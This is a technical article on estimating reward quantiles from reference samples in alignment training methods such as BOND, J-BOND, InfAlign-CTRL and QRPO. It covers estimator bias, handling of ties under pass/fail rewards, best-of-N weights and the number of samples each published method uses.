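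The series rule for two samples would give −0.5 to a completion that loses to exactly one reference sample and −1.5 to one that loses to both. It follows the logarithm better at high quantiles but worse at low ones. Sessa and colleagues tried a separate reward for completions that lose to only one sample and saw no gain.

Which reward the full BOND method used in its experiments is less clear. The preprint defines the reward with log p, then states that in practice the reward is p̂, and later writes it as log p̂ when introducing J-BOND. The conference version by Sessa and colleagues keeps both the logarithmic definition and the statement that the reward is p̂. With 16 samples, using log p̂ directly would give about one in 17 completions a reward of minus infinity at the start of training, so the experiments must have used either p̂ itself or some kind of floor.

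With the plain estimate, the reward is unbiased, but the optimal policy only approximates best-of-N. For N = 8, this policy multiplies the probability of the top completions by 7 and of median ones by 0.21, while best-of-8 multiplies them by 8 and 0.06, so the policy suppresses mediocre completions less than best-of-8 does.

### Powers and best-of-N weights

Some methods use the best-of-N weight N·p^(N−1) rather than its logarithm. Inserting p̂ overstates this weight on average for any N above 2, because p^(N−1) is convex in p. The relative error is roughly (N − 1)(N − 2)(1 − p)/(2Kp), so it grows with the square of N. For N = 8 and p = 0.9, the average of p̂^7 is 21% too high with ten samples and 2.3% too high with 100. For a median completion, it is about four times the true value with ten samples and still 22% too high with 100. The estimate therefore inflates the weights of mediocre completions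 more than those of good ones, which weakens best-of-N selection.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies such weights to another policy's existing answers to evaluate best-of-N sampling. It notes that the version with estimated probabilities is generally biased for any finite number of samples.

An unbiased alternative exists when K is at least N − 1:

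C(n, N − 1) / C(K, N − 1).

This is the share of all groups of N − 1 reference samples in which every sample scores no higher than the completion. The samples are independent, so any given group meets this condition with probability p^(N−1), and the share of groups that meet it therefore has expectation p^(N−1). Researchers use the same construction to evaluate code-writing models, where it estimates pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If K is smaller than N − 1, there are too few samples to form a group, and the limit on polynomials rules out any other unbiased estimate.

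The choice of estimator can change whether a completion should become more or less likely. In the running example, with n = 8, K = 10 and N = 8, inserting p̂ = 0.8 gives a weight of 8 × 0.21 = 1.7, so the completion should become more likely, whereas the unbiased estimate of 8 × 8/120 = 0.53 means it should become less likely. If p is 0.8, the true weight is 1.7. The unbiased estimate still averages to 1.7 over repeated draws of ten samples, because the count is often 9 or 10 and the high estimates at those counts offset the low one at n = 8.

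The unbiased estimate is noisier than the biased estimate, p̂^7. At p = 0.9 with ten samples and N = 8, its standard deviation is 0.39, against 0.33 for p̂^7, and its mean squared error is 0.16, against 0.12. The biased estimate is therefore the better guess for a single completion. The unbiased estimate is preferable when training averages over many prompts, because averaging cancels the noise but leaves the bias of p̂^7.

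Ousherovitch and Tewari work in a harder setting. They train models for later use with best-of-N sampling and multiply each completion's gradient by an estimate of N·p^(N−1), where p is the completion's reward quantile. The estimate comes from ranking the completion against others from the current policy. Memory limits often allow far fewer than N completions per prompt, for example four when N is 64. An unbiased estimate would then need at least 63 other completions.

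Their estimate also has a self-inclusion bias in the opposite direction from the one above. It counts only strictly lower scores but divides by the full batch size M, which includes the completion itself. The expected quantile is p(M − 1)/M, and the best of four completions gets 0.75. For N = 8, its weight is then 1.07, whereas its true weight averages 2.9. Ousherovitch and Tewari divide all weights by their batch average, which removes a common error in scale but doesn't correct errors in the relative weights.

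Besides smoothing, they propose keeping a buffer of past rewards, with less weight on older ones, so that the quantile can take finer values. The buffer they describe records only rewards and training steps. That suits generation without prompts, but a language model would need a separate buffer for each prompt, since reward scales differ between prompts.

Biased weights can still improve training. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested the method on a protein-generating model whose reward had a poor local optimum and a better one further away. After training for best-of-8, the best of eight samples had an average reward of 12.1, against 6.5 after ordinary reinforcement learning. On a second task, the averages were 9.4 and 8.3, and training for best-of-4 did about as well, at 9.6. These results don't show how much the bias hurts performance, because the comparison did not include unbiased weights.

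### Exponentials

InfAlign-CTRL applies its exponential directly to the estimated quantile. The average has an exact form. Each reference sample multiplies exp(t·p̂) by exp(t/K) with probability p and by 1 otherwise, and the samples are independent, so

E[ exp(t·p̂) ] = ( 1 − p + p·exp(t/K) )^K.

The table shows how far this exceeds exp(tp) at t = 10, the value that Balashankar and colleagues chose for best-of-4.

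| True quantile p | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 232% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 3.7% | 0.5% |

The percentages are highest in the middle of the scale, but the reward itself is small there. At K = 100, the largest absolute error is less than 2% of the maximum reward and occurs near p = 0.9. At K = 10, the largest absolute error is about 15% of the maximum reward.

The damage is easier to judge by how fast the average reward grows near the top of the scale. An exact exp(10p) grows there at a relative rate of 10, while the average reward from K samples grows at K(1 − exp(−10/K)), which is 9.5 with 100 samples, 6.3 with ten and 1.0 with one. A developer who sets t = 10 but draws only ten samples is therefore using a value closer to t = 6 for the best completions. Balashankar and colleagues found that t = 5 suits best-of-2, so ten samples would blur the difference between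 that setting and t = 10. The distortion is minor at their K of 100. Their safety reward, −exp(t·p) with t = −10, has the mirror-image error and overstates the penalty at p = 0.1 by 4.5% with 100 samples.

### Frozen noise in an unbiased method

The same formula describes what happens if a QRPO policy learns its stored targets exactly. It then multiplies each reference probability by exp(p̂/β)/Z. The exponent is right on average, but the multiplier is not. Over possible reference sets it averages

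( 1 − p + p·exp(1/(βK)) )^K / Z,

which is the InfAlign-CTRL expression with t = 1/β, divided by Z. At β = 0.1 the percentages in the table therefore apply to QRPO's probabilities. With ten reference samples, a completion at p = 0.9 ends up 41% too likely on average, and one at the median 3.3 times as likely as it should be. Lucky draws raise the probability by more than unlucky draws lower it.

The policy can't meet all these targets at once, because the target probabilities for every possible completion of a prompt would add up to 1.44 on average with ten samples and 1.04 with 100, instead of 1. But QRPO trains on only a few completions per prompt, so the policy can meet their targets by lowering the probability of completions outside the dataset.

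A weaker KL penalty makes the problem worse. At β = 0.01 and p = 0.99, which is typical of the optimal policy, the average excess is 44% even with 100 samples. Regression targets are unbiased only on average, so a policy benefits only if training averages over their individual errors. Fewer passes over the data, or new reference samples for each pass, make it harder for the network to memorise those errors.

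## Tied and discrete rewards

The calculations so far assumed that two completions of a prompt almost never receive the same score, but many rewards produce frequent ties. For example, a program that checks the final answer to a math problem returns 1 or 0, so most pairs of completions tie. The share of reference completions that score *no higher* than a given answer is then much larger than the share that score *lower*, and a developer has to choose between these shares or combine them. In QRPO, this choice can determine whether training makes wrong answers more or less likely.

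### Where ties come from

Pass/fail checks produce the most ties. If the reference policy succeeds with probability 0.2, two of its completions tie 68% of the time.

Coding rewards often have finer steps than pass/fail. For LeetCode problems, Matrenok and colleagues rewarded each program with the share of test cases it passed, using at most 100 tests per problem. They preferred this to a pass/fail reward partly because QRPO's theory assumes a continuous reward. They also found that some tests cover edge cases the problem doesn't specify, so a pass/fail reward could fail a good program that passes 99% of the tests. A pass rate can take up to 101 values, but programs often cluster on a few of them. For example, all programs that crash on every input score 0.

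A language model that grades answers from 1 to 9, as in the Apertus project, can give only nine different scores if it uses whole numbers.

Rounding also creates ties between scores that would otherwise differ. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, neighbouring values between 0.125 and 0.25 are about 0.001 apart. Average rewards in the QRPO chat experiments were roughly 0.13 to 0.20, so a reward model that used this format would give the same value to scores that differed by much less than 0.001.

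Finally, the reference policy may generate the same completion twice. This is rare for long answers but common for short ones, such as the answer to "What is the capital of France?". Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the most probable words, makes repeats more likely. In early experiments, Matrenok and colleagues saw less varied reference rewards and worse performance from the trained models at lower temperatures, so they kept the temperature at 1.

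### Four ways to count a tie

The probability that a random reference completion scores strictly lower than y is p<, and the probability that it scores no higher than y is p≤. Their difference is the probability of a tie. Among the K reference samples, L score lower than y and E score the same as y.

| Rule | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Count ties fully | p≤ | (L + E)/K |
| Do not count ties | p< | L/K |
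| Mid-rank | (p< + p≤)/2 | (L + E/2)/K |
| Break ties at random | a random point between p< and p≤ | (L + J)/K, with J a random whole number from 0 to E |

QRPO counts ties fully in its definition, algorithm and published code, as does the quantile estimate in BOND. Balashankar and colleagues use mid-rank for InfAlign-CTRL because they define the win rate with a tie as half a win. Ousherovitch and Tewari count only strictly lower scores.

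J-BOND has no explicit quantile, but its penalty involves the same choice about ties. In the main definition by Sessa and colleagues, a completion is penalised only if its reward is strictly lower than the rewards of both reference samples. A formula in their appendix also penalises ties, although the derivation that follows uses the strict version. The two versions are equivalent when the reward is continuous. With a pass/fail reward and a success probability of 0.2, a wrong answer is penalised 4% of the time under the strict version and every time under the other.

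### A pass/fail prompt

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.2. The table shows the reward for wrong and correct answers under each rule, the reference policy's average reward, and the optimal policy's success rate at β = 0.1.

| Rule | Wrong | Correct | Reference average | Optimal success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count ties fully | 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 65% |
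| Do not count ties | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 99.9% |
| Mid-rank | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 97% |
| Break ties at random | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 | 97% |

Only mid-rank and random tie-breaking keep the reference policy's average reward at one half on every prompt. Under mid-rank, this average is the policy's win rate against itself. Counting ties fully raises the average by half the probability that two reference completions tie, here 0.34, and leaving ties out lowers it by the same amount. Under either rule, the average varies from prompt to prompt with the number of ties.

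The optimal success rates differ because each rule sets a different distance between the quantiles of right and wrong answers. For a success probability s, this distance is s when ties count fully, 1 − s when they don't count, and always one half under mid-rank. A pass/fail quantile is the 0-or-1 reward multiplied by this distance, plus a constant for the prompt. Counting ties fully weakens the incentive on hard prompts. With s = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the odds of a correct answer by only 22%, whereas under mid-rank it multiplies them by 148 on every prompt. Leaving ties out gives the strongest incentive on the hardest prompts.

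Mid-rank therefore adds nothing to a pass/fail reward when a method maximises the KL-regularised objective directly. The per-prompt constant doesn't affect the optimum, and halving the reward has the same effect as doubling β. A developer using InfAlign-CTRL without a transformation could skip the reference samples on such prompts and train on the original reward.

Random tie-breaking leads to the same optimum as mid-rank, since the policy can't influence the random draw and training depends only on its average. But it adds noise, and for a wrong answer in the example, the draw alone has a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the mid-rank estimate from ten samples. Random tie-breaking does make the quantiles of reference completions exactly uniform again, which matters for transformations and best-of-N weights.

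### QRPO's partition function for discrete rewards

QRPO's constant Z, and the threshold of 0.77 it gives at β = 0.1, are correct only if the quantiles are uniformly distributed. In the pass/fail example, wrong answers have a quantile of 0.8, which is above the threshold, so QRPO would make them more likely. Its target is 1.35 times the reference probability for every wrong answer and ten times for every correct one. These target probabilities would sum to 3.1 instead of 1.

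Matrenok and colleagues derive a different constant for rewards with few possible values. The developer counts how often each value r_i occurs among the reference samples of a prompt, which gives estimated probabilities P̂(r_i). Adding up the probabilities of all values no higher than r_i gives its quantile F̂(r_i). The partition function is then a weighted sum,

Z(x) ≈ Σ P̂(r_i) · exp( f(F̂(r_i)) / β ), summed over the possible values,

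where f is the transformation, if any. With the true probabilities of the example and no transformation,

Z = 0.8 · exp(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · exp(1/0.1) ≈ 6,790,

and the threshold β log Z is 0.88. Wrong answers now fall below it and correct answers stay above. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by 0.44 and that of a correct one by 3.2, which gives the 65% in the table. A threshold calculated in this way always lies between the lowest and the highest reward, so it can't push every answer in the same direction.

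Changing the tie rule without changing the constant would only move the problem to other prompts. At β = 0.1 the continuous threshold has these effects:

- If ties count fully, wrong answers gain probability on prompts with a success rate below 23%.
- If ties don't count, correct answers lose probability on prompts with a success rate above 23%.
- Under mid-rank, correct answers lose probability on prompts with a success rate above 46%.

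Random tie-breaking makes the quantiles uniform, but its average effect is the same as that of mid-rank. The continuous constant would be correct only if the policy could control the tie-breaking draw as well as the answer.

Matrenok and colleagues recommend the discrete formula when the reward has fewer than about ten possible values. For more values they consider the continuous constant a decent approximation, and it doesn't require estimated probabilities. However, the accuracy of the approximation also depends on β. For m equally common values, the continuous constant is too small by a factor of

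u / (1 − exp(−u)), with u = 1/(mβ).

With ten values and β = 0.1, this factor is 1.6 and the correct threshold is 0.82 instead of 0.77. The third-best value has a quantile of 0.8, so even here using the continuous constant encourages answers that should be discouraged. With ten values, the factor rises to 10 at β = 0.01. With 100 values, it is 1.05 at β = 0.1 and 1.6 at β = 0.01. The number of values is a worse test of the continuous constant than whether the probability of a tie near the top of the scale is small compared with β.

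This may have happened in the LeetCode experiment. Matrenok and colleagues treated the pass rate as continuous and tried β values from 0.003 to 0.03. At β = 0.03 the continuous threshold is 0.895. On a problem where 90% of reference programs fail every test, each of those programs has a quantile of 0.9 and so would gain probability. The starting model passed only 21% of tests on average, so such problems could have been common. Still, the QRPO model reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO, the best of the other methods. Any error in the constant evidently didn't ruin training, though the comparison doesn't show how much better the discrete formula would have done.

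The discrete formula requires a per-prompt estimate of Z, which QRPO was designed to avoid. Matrenok and colleagues leave the noise in this estimate as an open question, and they ran no experiments with pass/fail rewards. In the example, with ten reference samples and β = 0.1, the target log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.35 for correct answers and 1.1 for wrong ones. This is no noisier than with a continuous reward, where the standard deviation at p = 0.8 is 1.3. But the estimate of log Z is too high by 0.28 on average, which makes the target probabilities about a quarter too low.

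### Prompts on which every sample ties

On a hard prompt, all the reference samples may fail. With ten samples, this happens 11% of the time if the success probability is 0.2 and 82% of the time if it is 0.02. Another failed answer then ties with all of them, so its estimated quantile is 1 if ties count fully, 0.5 if they count half (mid-rank) and 0 if they don't count.

These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they would still affect training under QRPO with the continuous constant. At β = 0.1, the target would make the failed answer ten times as likely as under the reference policy when ties count fully, about 15 times less likely under mid-rank, and about 2,200 times less likely when ties don't count. With the discrete constant, the target equals the reference probability under all three rules, so the first update doesn't change the answer's probability. A method that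 directly maximises the KL-regularised objective needs no correction.

The rules also differ when the training data contain a correct answer to a prompt on which all the reference samples failed. Such an answer may be the most useful example in the dataset, since it shows something the reference policy rarely does. Its estimated quantile is 1 under every rule. If ties count fully, however, a failed answer also gets 1, so the correct answer scores no higher. With the discrete constant, QRPO would then leave the probabilities of both answers unchanged. On an easy prompt where every reference sample passed, leaving ties out also fails to separate correct answers from wrong ones, because both get 0.

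Mid-rank keeps the values for right and wrong answers one half apart in both situations. A developer could use it in QRPO by replacing F̂(r_i) in the discrete formula with the mid-rank of each value. On the hard prompt, the correct answer's target would then be 148 times its reference probability. This is too high if the reference policy occasionally succeeds. With a true success probability of 0.02, for example, the factor should be 38. But the target still moves the policy in the right direction, whereas counting ties fully does not.

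### Best-of-N sampling with ties

For continuous rewards, best-of-N sampling multiplies the reference probability of a completion by N·p^(N−1). Sessa and colleagues derive the exact version for a language model, which has a countable set of completions and may draw one of them several times:

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · p≤^(N−1) · Σ (p</p≤)^(i−1), summed over i from 1 to N.

In the proof, draw i is the first of the N draws to produce y. The i − 1 draws before it must all score strictly lower, and the N − i draws after it must score no higher. Adding up the probabilities for every possible i gives the formula.

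The sum at the end corrects for repeated draws and lies between 1 and N. It is 1 for the worst completion, which best-of-N returns only if all N draws produce it. If a completion is good and individually improbable, p< and p≤ are almost equal, so every term is close to 1, the sum is close to N, and the formula reduces to the continuous one.

In BOND's reward, this factor appears as an extra term of at most log(N)/(N − 1), or 0.30 for N = 8. Sessa and colleagues observed that the term had no significant effect on training and left it out. This is expected in their experiment, where a T5 model generated summaries and a neural network scored them. Few summaries repeat, so the factor is close to N for nearly all of them, and a nearly constant term has little effect on training.

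This finding does not carry over to pass/fail rewards. Sessa and colleagues assume that no two different completions share a score, and suggest breaking any ties with an arbitrary fixed order. But the formula also holds for tied completions if best-of-N sampling returns the first of the best-scoring draws. In the pass/fail example with N = 8, the correction factor is then 4.2 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. Best-of-8 sampling succeeds 83% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight draws is correct. A policy trained to the optimum without the correction factor would succeed only 54% of the time.

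Mid-rank doesn't solve this problem. Using it in place of p in the weight p^(N−1) gives a success rate of 99%, which is too high. Random tie-breaking is exact here if the method averages the weight itself. The average of N·t^(N−1) over all points t between p< and p≤ is

( p≤^N − p<^N ) / ( p≤ − p< ),

and this equals the product of the last two factors in the formula for π_BoN. A developer can calculate it directly from the two shares and avoid the noise of the random draw, although estimates of p< and p≤ from finite samples still introduce the bias that affects all powers.

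### When single completions are likely

The same issue affects the theory of how far best-of-N sampling moves from the reference policy. Many papers give the KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is only an upper bound. Its simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N sampling returns the better output almost every time, and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69. The usual formula gives 3.6 at N = 100 and keeps growing.

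The formula's error depends on how likely single completions are. Beirami and colleagues show that if no completion has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 8, this bound is below 0.01 if no completion has a probability above about 1 in 11,000, which should easily hold for long answers. When N is much larger than the number of draws it usually takes to find the best completion, the error grows without limit.

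Beirami and colleagues also tested real prompts on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the likelihood or the brevity of the response as the reward. For the question about the capital of France, the formula clearly overestimated the divergence even at N of about 20. They chose these prompts by hand to illustrate different cases, so the results don't show how often the problem arises. They propose an estimator that uses the reference probability of the selected completion, and in their tests it followed the true divergence closely.

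Win rates have a similar limit. If ties count as half a win, best-of-N sampling has a win rate of at most N/(N + 1) against the reference policy, because the best of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be any of them. Repeated completions lower the win rate. In the example with two outputs, it can't exceed 0.75, because half of the reference policy's answers are the better output, which can only be tied.

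Pass/fail rewards lower both the KL divergence and the win rate, even when every completion is long and improbable. With a success probability of 0.2 and N = 8, returning the first correct draw gives a KL divergence of 0.92 and a win rate of 0.82, while the formulas for continuous rewards give 1.20 and 0.89. Breaking ties with an arbitrary fixed order would raise the divergence to 1.20 without producing more correct answers, because the policy would also have to learn that order. Balashankar and colleagues also assumed continuous rewards in the calculations they used to choose a transformation, so a developer with a pass/fail reward would need to repeat those calculations with the success rates of the actual prompts.

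## How many reference samples published methods use

Published methods have estimated quantiles from as few as 1 and as many as 100 reference samples per prompt.

| Method | Date | Trained models | Data | Reference samples (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOND | July 2024 | T5 | XSum news summaries | 16 in training, 32 in evaluation |
| J-BOND | July 2024 | Gemma 2B and 7B | Conversation prompts | 2 |
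| InfAlign-CTRL | 2025 | PaLM 2 S | Anthropic dialogues, Reddit summaries | 100 |
| QRPO | July 2025 | Llama 8B, Mistral 7B | Magpie-Air chat | 1 |
| QRPO | July 2025 | Llama 8B, Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback chat | 3 |
| QRPO | July 2025 | Llama 8B | LeetCode problems | 20 |

The two BOND entries are dated, since they concern T5 and the first Gemma models. Sessa and colleagues found that simple counting worked well on XSum even with few samples, but they didn't compare 16 samples with other numbers. Every 500 training steps, they used 32 samples to measure how far the policy still was from the best-of-N distribution. For J-BOND they used only two samples, because generating text is the main bottleneck in online training, and replaced the log-quantile reward with the fixed penalty described earlier.

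Balashankar and colleagues set K to 100 for all their tasks and for every transformation, including the plain quantile.

The QRPO models started from Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which were trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Magpie-Air has 98,000 training prompts, with completions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model than either. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 prompts, and its completions come from many different models and are of lower quality than the starting models' own. For the 2,641 LeetCode problems, Matrenok and colleagues drew 20 programs per problem from the model and used them as both training data and reference samples. Each program is therefore one of its own reference samples, which raises its expected quantile by up to 0.05. The best LeetCode model used β = 0.01, where the threshold is 0.954, so the first update made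 only programs that matched the best of the 20 more likely.

Even with one reference sample per prompt, the Llama model trained on Magpie-Air had a higher average reward, corrected for answer length, than the best SimPO, DPO and REBEL models on the same data.

### The QRPO sweep

Matrenok and colleagues also varied K directly by training the Llama model on Magpie-Air prompts with increasing numbers of reference samples and several values of β. ArmoRM, an open reward model for chat, scored the completions. In one set of runs, the training completions came from the starting model, which is also the reference policy. In the other, they came from the dataset, which the stronger model had generated. For each run, the researchers picked the best checkpoint on validation prompts and measured the average reward of its new answers to test prompts.

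Test reward rose steadily with K when the training completions came from the reference policy, but one or three reference samples were enough for nearly the best result when the completions came from the stronger model.

The better source of completions depended on the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the reference policy's own completions did better than the stronger model's from a fairly small K onward. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's completions gave the highest reward in the sweep, and the reference policy's own completions came close only with many reference samples.

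The error bars in this sweep come from repeating only the evaluation with three seeds, because repeating the training was too expensive. They show how much one trained model's score varies between sets of test answers, but not how much it would change if the developer drew different reference samples, which is the noise that a larger K is meant to reduce. The steady rise over many values of K is therefore better evidence than a difference between two neighbouring points. The sweep also covers only one model, one dataset and one reward model.

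The main Magpie-Air experiments all use K = 1 and give some idea of the size of the effect. DPO needs no reference samples, so its results on the same completions can serve as a rough control. The table averages test rewards over the two models, each trained with and without extra fine-tuning on the dataset's better completions.

| Training completions | QRPO, K = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| From the stronger model | 0.188 | 0.188 |
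| Best and worst of six from the reference policy | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Random pair from the reference policy | 0.177 | 0.185 |

QRPO matches DPO on the stronger model's completions and falls behind on the reference policy's own. For scale, the best QRPO models gained 0.045 (Llama) and 0.029 (Mistral) over their starting points. Correcting for answer length improves QRPO's results relative to DPO's in all three cases, but its advantage is still largest on the stronger model's completions (0.004, compared with about zero in the other two cases). This fits the sweep, although QRPO and DPO differ in more than their use of reference samples.

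The UltraFeedback runs with K = 3 gave mixed results. On random pairs from the reference policy, the Llama model did slightly better with QRPO than with DPO. For Mistral, no QRPO checkpoint from any of the nine hyperparameter settings beat the starting model on the validation prompts, while DPO raised the reward from 0.135 to 0.146. Noisy quantiles could explain this failure, but Matrenok and colleagues did not rerun these settings with more samples.

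### Completions from the reference policy

QRPO should make the top 23% of the reference policy's own completions more likely at β = 0.1, but only the top 1.7% at β = 0.003, where the quantile threshold is 0.983. With few reference samples, it is hard to tell which completions these are. For each number of reference samples K, the table shows how many completions the first update would make more likely and what share of them have a true quantile above the threshold. It assumes that rewards are continuous and that no completion is in its own reference set.

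| K | Raised at β = 0.1 | Correctly raised | Raised at β = 0.003 | Correctly raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 65% | 25% | 7% |
| 10 | 27% | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| 100 | 24% | 91% | 2% | 68% |

With one reference sample, the update makes half of all completions more likely, though at β = 0.1 most of those should have become less likely. The updates are still right on average because they differ in size. A completion that beats its reference sample moves up with a weight of 0.23, and one that loses moves down with a weight of 0.77. But training needs many similar cases before the errors cancel.

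These figures match both findings of the sweep for the reference policy's own completions. Selection keeps improving well beyond K = 10 samples, and the weaker penalty requires far more samples. At β = 0.003, selecting the right completions is less reliable even with 100 samples than it is with 10 at β = 0.1.

A completion's distance from the threshold matters as much as its position on the scale. The rejected and chosen completions that Matrenok and colleagues analysed, probably from Magpie-Air, have average quantiles of 0.45 and 0.91. At β = 0.1, these averages are 0.32 below and 0.14 above the threshold, compared with a margin of only 0.03 in the ten-sample example. If every completion had its group's average quantile, chosen completions would make up 67% of those raised with one reference sample, 89% with three and 97% with ten. As in the sweep, most of the improvement is achieved with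 three samples. Real completions vary around these averages, and some lie close to the threshold, so the true gain would be more gradual.

### Completions from a stronger model

Matrenok and colleagues attribute the flat curve for the stronger model's completions to those completions' high rewards, which lie in the right tail of the reference distribution. Few reference samples fall there, so drawing more doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise.

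A simpler possibility is that a very good completion beats almost every reference sample, so the first sample usually gives nearly the right answer. If the true quantile is p = 0.91, a single comparison gives an estimate of 1.0 in 91% of cases, which is only 0.09 too high.

The sampling formula favours this second explanation for typical chosen completions. More samples shrink the standard error by the same factor at the 0.91 quantile as at the median. The tail isn't very sparse there either, since on average about one reference sample in eleven scores higher. If sparseness were the obstacle, the curve should begin to rise once K reached about ten, but Matrenok and colleagues report only minimal gains from additional samples.

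For the very best completions, the two explanations describe the same event and differ only on whether an estimate of 1.0 is accurate enough. A completion at p = 0.999 will usually beat all of 100 reference samples, so its estimate is 1.0 whether K is 1 or 100. The error of 0.001 is small on the quantile scale, but at β = 0.003 it multiplies the target probability by 1.4. More samples could in principle correct this, but it would take thousands per prompt.

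Neither explanation applies to the rejected completions, which make up half of the training data. Their average quantile is 0.45, close to the median, where a single reference sample is least informative. Across both halves, the typical error with K = 1 is at most 0.41, depending on how widely the quantiles vary within each group. For random completions from the reference policy, the typical error is 0.41. The best of six reference completions, which some of the other runs used, has an average quantile of 0.86, close to the chosen completions' 0.91. The two sources of data therefore differ less on the quantile scale than the tail explanation implies.

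Precise quantiles may add little when the completions are good. At β = 0.003, QRPO lowers the probability of both completions in a typical pair and relies on lowering the worse one more, so the quantile estimates must rank the two correctly. A single reference sample shared by both completions never reverses their order. It separates them when its reward falls between theirs, which happens in about 46% of pairs, and otherwise gives both the same estimate. DPO uses only the order and reaches the same average reward on these data.

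Order can't be the full explanation, though, because DPO also does well on the reference policy's own completions, where QRPO with one sample does not. The stronger model's answers probably share qualities that the network can learn across many prompts, whereas the differences between two answers from the reference policy may depend more on the prompt. If so, noise would cancel more easily with the stronger model's answers. A sweep that trained on the chosen completions alone would help test this, because it would remove the comparison with a worse answer.

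### Noise across prompts and passes

With a plain quantile reward, errors can cancel across prompts as well as across samples for one prompt. Suppose the training data contain n prompts that teach the network the same thing, each with a completion at quantile p and its own K reference samples. The average of their estimates has standard deviation

√( p(1 − p) / (nK) ).

Only the product nK matters, so 1,000 such prompts with one sample each are as good as 10 with 100 each. At β = 0.1, the distance from the threshold is twice this noise when nK is about 17 for completions at 0.91, about 10 at 0.45 and about 700 at 0.8. A large chat dataset can easily provide this many comparisons for common features of good answers, but perhaps not for features that matter on only a few prompts.

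This may explain why QRPO could use so few reference samples per prompt on the chat datasets. K differs by a factor of 20 between Magpie-Air and LeetCode, but the reference samples total about 98,000 for Magpie-Air, 183,000 for UltraFeedback and 53,000 for LeetCode. Matrenok and colleagues don't give this as their reason, and the LeetCode samples also served as training data.

BOND provides some further evidence that information can be pooled across prompts. Sessa and colleagues trained a network to predict quantiles using one reference sample per prompt in each batch, and the resulting policy was about as good as one trained with quantiles estimated by counting over 16 samples.

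How often training reuses the same reference samples also matters. QRPO made one pass over its data, so the network had little chance to memorise the errors for individual prompts. J-BOND drew two new samples at every step. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 reference completions per prompt once, before training, and then trained for the equivalent of 80 passes, so an error in one prompt's stored scores affected its reward about 80 times. Such reuse is a reason to use a larger K than QRPO does, even without a transformation.

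### Transformations that stress one end of the scale

The exponential in InfAlign-CTRL makes the reward more sensitive to noise near the top of the scale. With 100 samples and p = 0.9, a typical error of 0.03 in the quantile changes the reward by about 35%, compared with about 3% for the plain quantile. Small samples also cause distortion, but it is minor at K = 100.

BOND has a similar difficulty with large N. The best-of-N weight is proportional to p^(N−1), so a small relative error in p becomes about N − 1 times as large in the weight. Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one of three reasons to avoid a large N. At p = 0.9 with 16 samples, the quantile has a relative error of 8%, and the weight has a relative error of about 58% for N = 8 and 125% for N = 16. J-BOND targets only best-of-2 at each step. With N = 2, the weight has the same relative error as the quantile. At p = 0.9,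 that error is 24% with two samples, less than half the 58% for N = 8 with 16 samples.

This calculation makes J-BOND's use of two samples look more reasonable, but it doesn't describe the algorithm exactly, because J-BOND uses its fixed penalty in place of the estimated weight. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher reward for the same KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, at four settings of the KL penalty. REINFORCE also drew two completions per prompt, though from the policy being trained. The comparison shows that two reference samples can be enough for a useful training signal, but it doesn't show how much four or 16 would have improved that signal.

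### Sample sizes that the papers do not compare

Balashankar and colleagues report results only for K = 100. That choice is reasonable given the exponential and the repeated passes, but the experiments don't show that a smaller K would have failed. For the plain quantile, 100 may well be more than necessary.

They also compared InfAlign-CTRL with GRPO, a widely used method that scores each completion relative to a group of others from the policy being trained. GRPO trained for only two passes so that the total number of scored completions was about equal. InfAlign-CTRL had the higher best-of-4 win rate, and standard win rates were similar. Both methods used 100 completions per prompt, so the comparison can't show how either would perform with fewer.

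Comparing results across papers doesn't isolate the effect of K, because the methods differ in other ways too. BOND and J-BOND also differ in model, task, N, reward formula and reference policy. QRPO with one sample and InfAlign-CTRL with 100 differ in training algorithm, KL penalty, transformation, source of completions and number of passes, so a good result with one sample in QRPO is weak evidence for using one sample in InfAlign-CTRL. Training InfAlign-CTRL with t = 10 on 10, 30 and 100 reference samples, with everything else unchanged, would show whether it needs a large K. Repeating the runs with the plain quantile would separate the effect of a distorted exponential from the effect of noise alone.

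## What the samples cost and how to need fewer

The reference policy generates K completions for each prompt, the reward function scores them, and the program stores the scores. During training, the program estimates each new completion's quantile by looking up where its score falls among the stored ones. Nearly all of the compute goes to generating the K completions. For the 98,000 prompts of Magpie-Air, 100 scores per prompt would fill about 39 megabytes, and finding a score's place in a sorted list of 100 takes at most seven comparisons.

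Scoring also usually takes little time. A reward model needs only one forward pass, a single run of the network over the finished text, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats this time as negligible. Rule-based rewards can be faster still. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes the training of Cantonese reasoning models, computing rewards took about 11 seconds over 150 steps. Scoring takes much longer if a language model writes an assessment before grading, or if a program has to run many slow tests.

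### The share of training time

Balashankar and colleagues estimate that their 100 reference samples per prompt took about 29% of total training time. They count in forward passes and assume that each reference sample costs one. Training on a completion costs three: a forward pass, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the network's weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic. Training lasted for the equivalent of 80 passes over the prompts, so the share is

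100 / (100 + 80 × 3) = 29%.

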